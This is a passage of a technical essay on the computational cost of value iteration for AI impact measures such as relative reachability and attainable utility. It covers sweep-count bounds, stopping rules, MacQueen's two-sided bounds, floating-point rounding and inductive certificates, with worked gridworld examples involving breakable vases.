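Here the designer can skip one of the two runs. Adding a constant c to every entry of a guess adds exactly γc to every entry of the next guess. *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound*, from the RL Theory lecture notes, uses this identity in its proofs. Because both runs start from constants, they are exactly γⁿ/(1−γ) apart at every state after n sweeps, so the designer can add that number to the lower bound to get the upper one. The true value can equal the upper bound. For the left-vase reward, n sweeps from 0 give (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which is below the true value by the full width of the interval.

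This table gives the smallest sufficient number of sweeps for a width of 0.01:

| γ | Reachability | Auxiliary values, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.996 | 1,149 | 2,527 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

RL Theory states the auxiliary count with 1−γ in the denominator instead of ln(1/γ). This formula is simpler but gives a slightly higher count than needed, by four sweeps at γ = 0.9 and five at 0.99 and 0.999.

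The right-hand column needs extra sweeps because a fixed width of 0.01 requires more relative accuracy as γ rises. That width is one part in a thousand of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9, but one part in a hundred thousand at γ = 0.999. Multiplying every reward by 1−γ while keeping the width at 0.01 removes the difference. The scaled value (1−γ)V is a weighted average of the rewards per step, with most weight on the near future, and lies between 0 and 1. The starting distance is then 1, the term ln(1/(1−γ)) disappears, and the reachability column applies. Each sweep still produces the same values, multiplied by 1−γ, so fewer sweeps are needed only because the required relative accuracy no longer rises with γ.

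Whether that is reasonable depends on the auxiliary reward. AUP divides by SCALE, which usually grows like 1/(1−γ), and when it does, the scaled width is the natural one to use. But some rewards have small values at every discount. In RL Theory's illustration, the best achievable value is 0.01, so a guarantee to within 0.5 is useless. Scaling can create the same problem. For example, an unlit candle that can yield at most nine units of reward is worth at most 0.009 per step at γ = 0.999, and a scaled interval of width 0.01 might not distinguish that from zero.

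### What a sweep costs

Neither formula includes the number of states. Rawat provides a check using a standard economic growth model, in which a planner chooses how much capital to keep for the next period. With γ = 0.96 and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, value iteration took 567 sweeps whether the model had 10, 200 or 500 levels of capital. The running time rose from 0.003 seconds to 2.5 and then to 31, because each sweep required more computation.

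A sweep over S states with A actions each takes on the order of S²A operations if every action can lead to every state, and far fewer if each action leads to only a few states. Relative reachability multiplies this by the number of targets. In a gridworld with 1,000 squares and four deterministic actions, one sweep handles 4,000 transitions. Treating every square as a target takes 2,000 runs, two per target, for a total of about 350 million transition updates at γ = 0.9 and about 37 billion at γ = 0.999. AUP with 30 auxiliary rewards needs one run per reward, or about 300 million updates at γ = 0.996.

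These numbers are manageable, so the discount factor is hardly a computational obstacle for a world of this size. If every action could lead to every square, each sweep would take a thousand times as much computation. Needing a hundred times as many sweeps could then make the certificate impractical to compute.

### Measured counts

An upper limit on the number of sweeps might be far too pessimistic, so Rawat counted how many value iteration needed when started at 0. One test problem is a machine that is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 1 and wears it out half the time, running a worn one earns 0.2, and replacing either costs 0.5. The other test used random processes with fifty states, rewards between 0 and 1 and no choice of action, over 30 seeds. No value in either problem exceeds 1/(1−γ) in size, so the formula for unscaled auxiliary values applies to both.

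| Problem and largest allowed error | γ | Sweeps by the formula | Sweeps measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 0.01 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Machine, 0.01 | 0.9 | 66 | 59 |
| Machine, 0.01 | 0.99 | 917 | 847 |
| Fifty states, 0.001 | 0.9 | 88 | 81 |
| Fifty states, 0.001 | 0.99 | 1,146 | 1,075 |
| Fifty states, 0.001 | 0.999 | 13,809 | 13,097 |

For γ ≥ 0.9, the measured counts are within about 11 per cent of the formula. Most of the gap arises because the formula allows for true values as large as 1/(1−γ), while the largest in these problems is about half that. It is 5.34 instead of 10 for the machine at γ = 0.9, and 493 instead of 1,000 for the fifty-state processes at γ = 0.999. Halving the initial distance from the true values saves one half-life of the discount, or about 69 sweeps at γ = 0.99.

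Rawat knew the exact values of these small problems, so could measure the error directly. A designer who doesn't know them has to rely on the formula or use a stopping rule that estimates the error from the run itself. No general formula can guarantee a faster rate than γ. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) credits Howard with showing in 1960 that some MDPs converge at that rate, but also finds that convergence is often much faster in practice.

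### Finding the best policy can take as long

Value iteration can find the best policy before its values converge. On Rawat's machine at γ = 0.9, it settled on the best policy at the second sweep, when the values were still far off. That policy is to run a good machine and replace a worn one. If this always happened, the designer could stop early and compute the policy's value exactly by solving a system of linear equations.

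Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, constructed an example with three states where it doesn't happen. Their example uses costs, so lower is better. Think of a robot that finds a dripping tap. If it leaves the tap alone, it pays nothing now and 1 at every later step, for a total of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). If it repairs the tap, it pays γ²/(1−γ) at once and nothing afterwards. Repair is cheaper, and the difference is

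γ/(1−γ) − γ²/(1−γ) = γ

At γ = 0.99 the totals are 99 and 98.01.

Value iteration starts from 0. The cost of the repair is immediate, so its estimate is correct from the first sweep. The cost of the drip builds up one step at a time, and after n sweeps the estimate for leaving the tap alone is γ(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ). This stays below the cost of the repair as long as 1−γⁿ is less than γ. The policy therefore remains wrong until γⁿ has fallen to 1−γ, which takes

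n ≥ ln(1/(1−γ)) / ln(1/γ) ≥ ½ · 1/(1−γ) · ln(1/(1−γ))

The second inequality holds for γ of at least ½, where ln(1/γ) is at most 2(1−γ). For γ near one the factor ½ is too cautious, and the true count is almost twice the simple bound:

| γ | Cost of leaving the tap | Cost of repair | Sweeps until the policy is right | Simple lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 22 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98.01 | 459 | 231 |
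| 0.996 | 249 | 248.004 | 1,378 | 691 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 998.001 | 6,905 | 3,454 |

Starting from some other constant doesn't help, because it shifts both estimates by the same amount and leaves the comparison as it was.

The logarithm has the same origin as the extra term for unscaled auxiliary values. The gap between the two costs stays near 1 while the costs grow with the effective horizon, so the relative difference between the two choices shrinks. If the repair cost half as much as the drip at every γ, the policy would be right after one half-life. The number of iterations would still grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), because the drip's cost takes about an effective horizon to accumulate.

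### Exactly optimal and nearly optimal policies

In the tap example, the gap between the best and second-best choices is γ. A smaller gap takes longer to resolve, and the contraction argument gives no lower bound on the gap. Bounding the time to reach an exactly optimal policy therefore requires a limit on how close the values of two policies can be without being equal.

Tseng found such a limit in 1990 by counting digits. In the sketch that Littman and colleagues give of the argument, B is the number of bits needed to write down any single probability or cost. The contraction leads to an ε-optimal policy, one that is within ε of the best at every state, after at most

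n ≤ [ B + log(1/ε) + log(1/(1−γ)) + 1 ] / (1−γ)

sweeps. The optimal values also solve a linear program whose coefficients have at most B bits. Solutions of such programs are fractions whose length is polynomial in B and the size of the problem, say B\* bits. Fractions of limited length can't be arbitrarily close without being equal, so a policy within 1/2^(B\*+1) of optimal must be optimal. Putting this value of ε into the bound gives a number of sweeps that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, B and 1/(1−γ).

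The dependence on B is unavoidable, as Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, show with another three-state example. At the starting state, one action leads to a state that pays 1 at every step from then on, worth γ/(1−γ) in total. Each of k other actions pays a lump sum at once and leads to a state that pays nothing. The lump sum for action i is

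γ/(1−γ) · (1 − e^(−M_i))

where M_1, M_2, … is any increasing sequence of whole numbers. The steady income is always best, but it beats the largest lump sum only by the fraction e^(−M_k). Value iteration from 0 keeps choosing the lump sum until γⁿ has shrunk to that fraction, which takes M_k / ln(1/γ) sweeps.

The number of sweeps can grow arbitrarily fast with the number of actions, because M_k can. Feinberg and Huang take M_k = e^(k+3), where k+3 is the total number of state-action pairs. With ten such pairs and γ = 0.5, value iteration needs more than 31,000 sweeps, although the effective horizon is two steps. This is consistent with Tseng's bound, which grows with the number of digits in the input, because writing a number that close to γ/(1−γ) takes many digits. Feinberg and Huang assume exact arithmetic and treat every number as the same size, however many digits it has. An algorithm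 whose operation count is polynomial by that measure is strongly polynomial, and value iteration is not, even at a fixed γ.

For an impact penalty the result is harmless. The penalty uses the auxiliary value, not the policy, and choosing the lump sum lowers the value by a fraction too small to matter. What the designer needs is a bound for nearly optimal policies. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Complexity bounds for approximately solving discounted MDPs by value iterations*, prove that value iteration finds an ε-optimal policy within

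n = max{ ⌈ ln( [ s₁ + (1+γ) · s₀ ] / [ (1−γ) · ε ] ) / ln(1/γ) ⌉, 1 }

sweeps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here s₁ is the span of the best one-step rewards, the largest minus the smallest across states, and s₀ is the span of the starting guess. The number of digits has disappeared, and so has the number of actions.

The derivation bounds the span of the change from one sweep to the next. The span of the first change is at most s₁ + (1+γ)s₀, and each further sweep multiplies it by at most γ. Once the span is at most (1−γ)ε/γ, the policy that attains the maximum in the latest sweep is ε-optimal. Solving for n gives the formula.

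In the original paper, α is the discount factor, R is s₁, V is s₀, and γ measures how much the transition probabilities of different actions overlap. An earlier version, Feinberg and He's *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020), swaps the definitions of R and V in its introduction but uses them as above in its proof. Using the introduction's definitions gives too low a count whenever the starting guess has a larger span than the rewards. For example, with s₀ = 10, s₁ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the count is about five sweeps too low.

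With a constant starting guess, s₀ is zero. For rewards between 0 and 1, s₁ is at most 1, and the formula then gives the same counts as the column for unscaled auxiliary values, such as 917 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. So the sweeps that certify the value to within ε also suffice for a policy within ε of the best. RL Theory proves more generally that if a guess is off by at most e at every state, the policy that looks best under it loses at most 2γe/(1−γ), and that no smaller constant works for every guess. At γ = 0.99, using this bound to guarantee a policy within 0.01 of the best would require values accurate to about 0.00005, which takes 1,443 sweeps. This count is higher because the bound also covers the guesses with the largest loss, which value iteration from a constant start doesn't produce.

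Feinberg and He's count also never falls as γ rises, so a designer comparing several discount factors can use the number of sweeps needed for the largest one for all of them. By contrast, the number of sweeps needed to reach an exactly optimal policy can fall as γ rises. In another of their examples, one action gives a reward of 2 once and another gives 1 at every step, so the two are worth the same at γ = 0.5. Just above 0.5 the repeated reward is slightly better, but the number of sweeps needed to identify it as better grows without limit as γ approaches 0.5 from above. It takes 4 sweeps at γ = 0.6, 6 at 0.51 and 9 at 0.501. Near such a tie the two policies have almost the same value, so the designer loses little by accepting a nearly optimal one.

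These counts are for value iteration, and the problem may take less computation with another method. RL Theory gives a lower bound for every algorithm that reads its MDP from tables and guarantees a nearly optimal policy. In its construction, a third of the states give reward 1 forever and a third give reward 0 forever. Each remaining state has a single action that leads to the rewarding group, and an algorithm has to search the transition tables to find it. The search takes on the order of S²A operations, about as many as one sweep of value iteration, whatever the discount factor. The bound does not rule out solvers whose work grows more slowly than value iteration's as γ approaches one, and policy iteration and linear programming are the obvious candidates.

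## How tight the bound is when the computation stops

The sweep counts above are worst-case figures. The designer can also stop the run once a sweep changes the values by less than a threshold that depends on γ.

Let v_n be the values after n sweeps and V the true values. Since the Bellman operator leaves V unchanged, the contraction gives

‖V − v_n‖ ≤ γ · ‖V − v_{n−1}‖

The distance from V to the old guess is at most the distance from V to the new guess plus the distance between the two guesses:

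‖V − v_{n−1}‖ ≤ ‖V − v_n‖ + ‖v_n − v_{n−1}‖

Putting the second line into the first and collecting terms gives

‖V − v_n‖ ≤ γ/(1−γ) · ‖v_n − v_{n−1}‖

The true error is therefore at most γ/(1−γ) times the last change. The last change is the Bellman residual of v_{n−1}, the most that one more sweep changes any state's value. The multiplier is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, because each later sweep can change the values by up to γ times as much as the one before it, and these changes can all be in the same direction.

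| γ | Multiplier | Guaranteed error when the last change is 10⁻⁶ | Last change needed to guarantee an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.000009 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 1 | 0.00000001 |

A fixed threshold of 10⁻⁶ is strict at γ = 0.9 and still reasonable at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999999 it guarantees only an error of at most 1, which is useless for a reachability value because any guess between 0 and 1 meets that bound.

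Programs that verify probabilistic systems stopped when the last change fell below a fixed threshold for about a decade, until Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that a small last change does not bound the error (Hartmanns, 2021, *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*). Those programs compute undiscounted probabilities, for which no finite multiplier converts the last change into an error bound. When γ is below 1, such a multiplier exists, and the designer only has to apply it.

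### A lost option that looks intact

Suppose the left vase in the room is broken. The agent can't get back to "both intact", so the true score of that option is 0. Now start value iteration from 1 everywhere. As in the earlier count, the score after n sweeps is γⁿ, so the nth sweep has changed it by

γ^(n−1) − γⁿ = γ^(n−1) · (1−γ)

At γ = 0.999, the first sweep changes the score by only 0.001. A rule that stops when the change is 0.001 or less therefore stops there and returns a score of 0.999 for an option that no longer exists. Relative reachability would then count the broken vase as a loss of 0.001 instead of 1. At γ = 0.999999, even a threshold of 10⁻⁶ stops the computation after the first sweep.

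Here, multiplying the nth change by γ/(1−γ) gives γⁿ, which is exactly the true error, so no smaller multiplier would give a valid bound for every MDP.

Starting from 0 everywhere except the target avoids this mistake. The lost option's score is 0 from the beginning and stays there. But a run from 0 underestimates options that are slow to reach. Say the storeroom has a jammed door that opens on one attempt in a thousand, and a failed attempt changes nothing. At γ = 0.999 the score from in front of the door solves

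R = γ · (0.001 + 0.999 · R)

which gives about 0.5. The first sweep from 0 raises the score to 0.001, and the first sweep from 1 lowers it to 0.999. Both changes are about 0.001, so the careless rule accepts either answer, depending on where the run started.

A stopping rule that checks only the agent's current state can stop too early, even in a deterministic world. If the storeroom is 50 steps away, that state's score stays at 0 for 49 sweeps and then jumps to γ^50. Scores nearer the storeroom change during those sweeps, so checking the largest change over all states prevents the error.

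### What one run from zero can certify

With the multiplier, a run from 0 can certify a lost option in far fewer sweeps than the paired runs from 0 and 1 used for the earlier counts. In a room where an attempt to mend both vases works one time in a million, the paired runs needed 4,599 sweeps at γ = 0.999 to come within 0.01 of each other. The first sweep from 0 changes the score of "both intact" by about 0.000001. Multiplying that change by 999 shows that the true score is below 0.001, so one sweep is enough.

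If mending is impossible, the residual is exactly 0 in every broken state. The agent can't leave the set of broken states, so the bound applies to that set separately and proves that the score there is 0.

The jammed door takes longer because its score builds up slowly. In a run that starts at 0, the bound falls below 0.01 after 2,302 sweeps, and the true error does so after 1,955.

The bound can also be far larger than the true error. With the blow that breaks the left vase half the time, each sweep roughly halves the error in the score of "left broken", so the remaining changes add up to about as much as the last one. At γ = 0.999 the bound still multiplies the last change by 999 and overstates the error about a thousandfold. This adds only about ten sweeps, because ten halvings shrink the bound about a thousandfold. The true error falls below 0.01 after 7 sweeps, and the bound does after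 17.

### Two-sided bounds

When a run for auxiliary values starts from 0, its error usually stays large for as long as the bound indicates. In many worlds, though, the error is nearly the same at every state, so the designer can estimate it and add it back.

MacQueen (1965), in *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*, showed how to do this with a guarantee. Let m be the smallest entry of the last change v_n − v_{n−1}, and M the largest. Either can be negative. Then at every state

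v_n + γ/(1−γ) · m ≤ V ≤ v_n + γ/(1−γ) · M

The lecture notes *Value and Policy Iteration* (2009) prove this from two facts used earlier: the Bellman operator preserves order, and it turns an added constant c into γc. The proof of the upper bound starts from v_n ≤ v_{n−1} + M. Applying the operator to both sides gives v_{n+1} ≤ v_n + γM, applying it again gives v_{n+2} ≤ v_{n+1} + γ²M, and so on. Summing these inequalities from v_{n+1} onward gives V ≤ v_n + (γ + γ² + …) · M. The lower bound works the same way.

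The interval has the same width at every state, γ/(1−γ) · (M − m), where M − m is the span of the last change. If the last change is equal at every state, its span is zero and no uncertainty remains, however large the change is.

In the cloth example from the section on attainable utility, two sweeps are enough to find the exact values at any γ if the vase can't break. The reward is again 1 for each step that begins with the vase in view. With all values starting at 0, the first sweep gives 1 for the uncovered state and 0 for the covered one, and the second gives 1+γ and γ. Both values rise by γ in the second sweep, so the span is zero and the upper and lower bounds are equal. Adding γ²/(1−γ) to each value gives the exact values, 1/(1−γ) and γ/(1−γ). Without this correction, the values after two sweeps at γ = 0.999 are too low by about 998.

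MacQueen tried the method on a car replacement problem from Howard's 1960 book. After 25 sweeps, both bounds were within 1.3 per cent of the true value and their midpoint was within 0.08 per cent. The uncorrected method, which does essentially the same computations, gave an estimate that was 40.5 per cent too low after 25 sweeps and still 1.1 per cent too low after 160.

On the machine from Rawat's tests, the bounds reach a width of 0.01 after 10 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and after 14 at γ = 0.99. The uncorrected values took 59 and 847 sweeps to get within 0.01. Each sweep changes the values of the good and the worn machine. Under the best policy, the difference between these two changes is multiplied by γ/2 per sweep, while their common part is multiplied by γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds only four sweeps for the bounds, and most of those come from the multiplier growing from 9 to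 99.

### Stopping on the span

To get an interval of width ε at every state, the designer can stop when

span(v_n − v_{n−1}) ≤ (1−γ)/γ · ε

The midpoint of the interval is then within ε/2 of the true value. Feinberg and He use this stopping condition to count the sweeps needed for an ε-optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, says that it isn't obvious when to stop value iteration and that the span rule may stop earlier than a rule based on the residual. *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1975) tightens the bounds further by solving a linear program with a single constraint, and uses them to discard actions that can't be optimal.

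The span works for choosing policies because a constant error doesn't affect comparisons. If every entry of a guess is too low by 500, the value of each action is too low by 500γ, so the best action doesn't change. The difference in value between any two states is also correct. AUP's PENALTY is built from differences between action values, Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing), so it can be accurate long before the auxiliary values are. SCALE depends on the values themselves, so it needs the added constant.

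The two-sided bounds help less with reachability. The update keeps the target's score at 1, so the target's change is always 0, which means m can't be positive and M can't be negative. The bounds still hold, but they can't move the whole interval up or down. For the lost option iterated from 1, they give an interval from 0 to γⁿ, which is no narrower than before.

In the breakable vase example, the method doesn't tighten the bound for auxiliary values either. With the left-vase reward and starting from 0, the nth sweep adds γ^(n−1) where the vase is intact and nothing where it is broken, so the span is γ^(n−1). The interval is then γⁿ/(1−γ) wide, the same as the bound known before the run. At γ = 0.999, a width of 0.01 still takes 11,508 sweeps.

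In this example, one end of each interval is correct from the first sweep, and only the other end converges slowly. The upper bound for the intact states is always 1/(1−γ), and the lower bound for the broken states is always 0. The agent can't leave the set of broken states, so the designer can bound them separately and find at once that their value is 0. The designer can't do this for the intact states, because the agent can leave them by breaking the vase.

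### Rounding errors

*Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) analyses a broad class of stopping rules for controllers that must keep a system stable. Its bounds on the distance from the optimum depend on the stopping rule and stay finite even at γ = 1. Like all the bounds above, they assume that the computer carries out every sweep exactly, although real computers introduce rounding errors.

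Suppose that rounding adds an error of at most e to each entry in every sweep. The next sweep multiplies the old error by γ and adds a new one, so the total is at most

e · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = e/(1−γ)

The errors reach this limit if they are all in the same direction. Rawat makes the related point that, under a fixed policy, the error in the value can be exactly the effective horizon times the error in the reward.

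Standard 64-bit numbers have a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. If each sweep rounds once, the accumulated error in a reachability is at most about 10⁻¹³ at γ = 0.999 and 10⁻¹⁰ at γ = 0.999999. Auxiliary values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), and their rounding errors grow with them, so the corresponding limits are about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴. Few designers would notice errors of these sizes. MacQueen's version of the algorithm subtracts the value of one reference state after every sweep, which keeps the numbers smaller and usually reduces the error further.

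With 32-bit numbers the relative error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is large enough to cause problems when γ is high. For the left-vase reward at γ = 0.999999, the true value is 1,000,000. The nearest 32-bit number to this γ has an effective horizon of about 987,000, but the computed value stops changing at about 956,000. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers in this range are 1/16 apart, so once a sweep should add less than 1/32, the computer rounds the addition away. The last change is then exactly 0, and the formula gives an error of 0 for a value that is 44,000 too low.

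Exact fractions would avoid this, but Hartmanns considers them impractical for interval iteration on large models because the ever smaller differences between sweeps take too much time and memory to represent. Interval iteration makes two runs, one from a lower bound and one from an upper bound. Hartmanns instead has the processor round every operation down in the first run and up in the second. The interval may end up slightly too wide, but it always contains the true value.

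Hartmanns also shows that a sound algorithm can give a wrong answer if the arithmetic is too imprecise. In his example, a system reaches its goal with probability ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, and the task is to check whether this probability is at most ½. Storm and mcsta, two programs for checking such properties, wrongly returned yes even with algorithms meant to be sound, because 64-bit numbers are not precise enough to separate the probability from ½. An error this small matters only for a yes-or-no question where the true value is almost exactly at the threshold. Such a question could arise with an impact penalty if the designer wants to know whether one action has a strictly lower penalty than another.

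Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, proved a complete implementation of interval iteration correct. Their computer-checked proof covers the mathematics, the directed rounding and the low-level code, and the verified program was about as fast as existing tools. They point to two earlier problems that justify this effort. The published description of another sound algorithm had an omission that caused trouble on only 1 of 78 benchmark models, and mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never converged on some inputs. The verified program computes undiscounted reachability, but a designer can use it for discounted reachability by adding the state "over" to the model.

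Directed rounding doesn't remove the amplification. The two runs stop approaching each other once the rounding in each sweep is as large as the sweep's progress, so when γ is very close to one, the interval can't shrink below a certain width.

### When the span shrinks faster than γ

The bounds met after two sweeps for the cloth and after 11,508 for the breakable vase. The counts differ because the span shrinks at different rates, depending on how much the possible futures of different states have in common.

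Feinberg and He use a coefficient that measures this for a single step. Call it κ:

κ = max over (x, a) and (y, b) of [ 1 − Σ_z min( p(z | x, a), p(z | y, b) ) ]

The sum is the overlap between the two state-action pairs' distributions over next states. κ is 1 minus the smallest overlap in the model. It is 0 if all pairs have the same distribution, and 1 if two pairs have no possible next state in common.

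*Computational complexity of value interation* (2023), a set of course notes, proves that for any guesses u and v

span(Bu − Bv) ≤ γκ · span(u − v)

Each application of B averages over next states. When one average is subtracted from another, the weight they both put on the same next state cancels. Only the remaining fraction of the weight, at most κ, can make the two results differ.

Suppose a caretaker restores the room to "both intact" with probability 0.1 at every step, whatever the agent does. Any two state-action pairs now overlap by at least 0.1, so κ is 0.9. With γ = 0.999, rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant start, Feinberg and He's formula gives 110 sweeps for ε = 0.01, compared with 11,508 without the caretaker. The computation needs fewer sweeps because the caretaker eventually repairs any damage.

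κ is rarely this helpful. In a deterministic model each action leads to a single next state, so two actions with different destinations don't overlap at all. κ is therefore 1 as soon as two policies have different transition probabilities, which is the case in almost every gridworld. Chance doesn't help much if the moves are local, since a step in one corner of a map and a step in another have no next state in common. Even finding κ can take longer than solving the problem. A gridworld with 1,000 squares and four actions has about eight million couples of state-action pairs to compare. Feinberg and He mention a cheaper upper bound on κ, which adds up the smallest probability that any pair gives to each next state.

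They also show that the general bound can be exact when κ = 1. In their example, the agent makes one irreversible choice between a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives −1. From a suitable starting guess, each sweep multiplies the span of the change by exactly γ. At γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, the span rule stops after about 12,200 sweeps, as the formula predicts.

### Faster convergence under a unichain policy

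κ looks one step ahead and considers every pair of actions, including actions that no sensible policy would take. Looking further ahead along the best policy gives a stronger result. Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms*, proved that value iteration eventually converges faster than γ if the best policy can get from every state to every other and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle.

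In their later paper, Mustafin and colleagues weaken the condition. The best policy has to be unique, unichain and aperiodic. Unichain means that its long-run behaviour ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, and aperiodic means that it doesn't visit that set in a fixed rhythm. Let S be the number of states. Then every S² sweeps multiply the span of the error by at most

γ^(S²) · ι

where ι is a number below 1 that depends on the MDP. The average rate per sweep is strictly below γ, and the result also holds at γ = 1, where all of the shrinking comes from ι.

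In the proof, every other policy is worse by some definite margin because the best policy is unique. Each sweep therefore contains at least a small share of the best policy's transitions, even while value iteration still picks wrong actions. After S² steps under the best policy, there is some chance of being in each of the long-run states, whatever the starting state. The updates of all states therefore share a part, which cancels in the span.

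Mustafin and colleagues tested this on an MDP with nine states in three groups, "heaven", "purgatory" and "hell", with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and some chance of moving between the groups. The span still shrank quickly when they raised γ from 0.8 to 0.999, both in this MDP and in a random one with ten states.

The theorem doesn't give a usable sweep count, because ι can be extremely close to 1. Its formula raises the smallest transition probability to the power S². On Rawat's two-state machine, the most favourable constants guarantee a rate of about 0.87 per sweep at γ = 0.9, but the actual rate is 0.45. With a thousand states the exponent is a million, and the guaranteed improvement over γ is too small to matter. Mustafin and colleagues call the bound conservative and don't claim that ι is tight.

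A designer doesn't need to know ι, because the two-sided bounds use the span computed during the run. If the span shrinks fast, the run stops early with a valid interval, even if no one has proved that it would.

A unichain policy doesn't guarantee an early stop either. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) strengthens an earlier result to show that for any number of sweeps n, and any method in a broad class that includes value iteration, some MDP leaves an error of at least γⁿ/(1−γ). These MDPs are hard because their structure grows with n, and they needn't contain an action that permanently lowers the long-run reward. In a long corridor, for instance, a reward at the far end takes as many sweeps as there are squares to affect the value at the start.

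### The unichain condition in a room with breakable vases

None of these papers deals with impact measures, so applying their conditions to one is an inference. That inference suggests the faster rate is least likely to appear where it is most needed for an impact measure.

Under the left-vase reward, the best policy leaves an intact vase alone, and a broken vase stays broken. The policy therefore has at least two separate long-run sets, which makes it multichain, so the theorem doesn't apply. Mustafin and colleagues say their analysis leaves out this case, in which no policy can leave one set of states and another set earns more. The best policy also isn't unique, because every action is worth 0 once the vase is broken. Tiny changes to the rewards could break these ties, but the policy would still be multichain because no action repairs the vase.

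The faster rate fails in this example because the span shrinks by a factor of exactly γ per sweep. The same should hold, at least approximately, whenever two long-run sets have different average rewards. When γ is near one and the values start at 0, the nth sweep eventually changes the values in each set by about γ^(n−1) times the average reward there. The difference between these changes shrinks by a factor of about γ per sweep, and the span can't shrink much faster.

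Zurek and Chen call an action gain-dropping if it lowers the best long-run average reward the agent can expect. Such an action always risks reaching a state from which no policy is certain to return. Breaking the left vase is gain-dropping under the left-vase reward. As γ approaches one, only losses of this kind keep a fixed share of the AUP ratio, so the damage still included in AUP at a high γ is the same damage that slows certification.

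Reachability has a simpler version of the same problem. If some states can't reach the target, the target is one long-run set and those states contain at least one other. The condition can therefore hold only if every state can reach the target, in which case there is no loss to certify.

There are several exceptions for auxiliary values:

- The reward may favour broken vases. An agent that earns 1 for every step with both vases broken will break them wherever it starts, so all its runs end in the same state.
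- Something may repair the damage. If a broken vase mends itself with probability q per step, the span for the left-vase reward shrinks by γ(1−q) per sweep. This helps a lot at q = 0.1 and hardly at all at one in a million.
- The reward may not depend on the vase. The policy is then multichain, because the agent behaves the same way in two separate copies of the room. The values in the two copies are equal, though, and the span can still shrink quickly.
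- The option may be one that the agent would use up anyway. The best policy burns the candle from the earlier example, so every run ends without a candle. After about a dozen sweeps all the changes are equal and the bounds meet, even though destroying an unlit candle is irreversible.

Random auxiliary rewards, which AUP uses by default, can fall under the first exception. Suppose there are k breakable vases, every combination of broken and intact vases has the same number of states, and the agent can walk anywhere and wait there. With γ close to one, the best policy goes to the state with the highest reward the agent can still reach. All runs end in the same place only if the highest reward overall is in a state where every vase is broken. This has probability 1/2^k, or about one in a thousand for ten vases. In a world with many fragile objects, nearly all of the 30 random rewards would have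 multichain best policies.

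## Certificates and solvers that depend less on the discount factor

In a room where nothing repairs a broken vase, value iteration needs thousands of sweeps at γ = 0.999, and a better stopping rule barely helps. But the designer can get the numbers another way, because one application of the Bellman operator can prove a bound no matter how it was computed, as in the left-vase example. This check takes the same number of operations at every γ.

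### Why one update is enough

Suppose one update does not raise a vector u at any state, so that Bu ≤ u everywhere. Then u is an upper bound on the true values V. To see this, let D be the largest value of V − u over all states, let x be a state where it occurs, and let a be the best action there. Then

V(x) = r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · V(z)

≤ r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · [ u(z) + D ]

≤ (Bu)(x) + γD ≤ u(x) + γD

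Since V(x) = u(x) + D, this means D ≤ γD. With γ below 1, D can't be positive, so V ≤ u everywhere.

The reverse holds for lower bounds. Suppose Bu ≥ u everywhere. Now let D be the largest value of u − V, let x be a state where it occurs, and let a be the best action there when u supplies the next values. Then

u(x) ≤ (Bu)(x) = r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · u(z) ≤ V(x) + γD

and again D ≤ γD, so u is nowhere above V. Vectors that pass either test are inductive certificates. The same tests work for reachability.

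The upper-bound test must check every action in every state, because any of them might give a value above u. The lower-bound test needs to check only one good action per state, provided the certificate names it. In the gridworld with 1,000 squares and four deterministic actions, this means checking 4,000 transitions per target for an upper bound and 1,000 for a lower bound. Checking both bounds for all 1,000 targets takes five million transition updates, whereas computing them with paired runs at γ = 0.999 took about 37 billion.

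Two upper certificates can also be combined by taking the smaller entry at each state. The result is an upper certificate because its update is no larger than the update of either original. A designer with one bound that is tight near the storeroom and another that is tight near the vases can therefore get a single bound that is tight near both.

### Turning an approximate solution into a certificate

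Most solvers return a vector v that is slightly wrong and fails both tests by a small amount. Suppose one update raises no entry of v by more than δ. Then for any constant c

B(v + c) = Bv + γc ≤ v + δ + γc

The right-hand side is at most v + c whenever c ≥ δ/(1−γ), so v + δ/(1−γ) is an upper certificate. By the same argument, if one update lowers no entry by more than δ′, then v − δ′/(1−γ) is a lower certificate.

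The check still takes a single update, but the slack grows with the effective horizon, as does the error bound for a given last change.

The constant slack allows for an error of δ at every step of a whole effective horizon. For a lower bound on reachability this is often far too cautious, because errors stop accumulating once the agent arrives. Fix a policy and let w(x) be the expected discounted number of steps it takes to reach the target from x:

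w = 0 at the target, and elsewhere w(x) = 1 + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · w(z)

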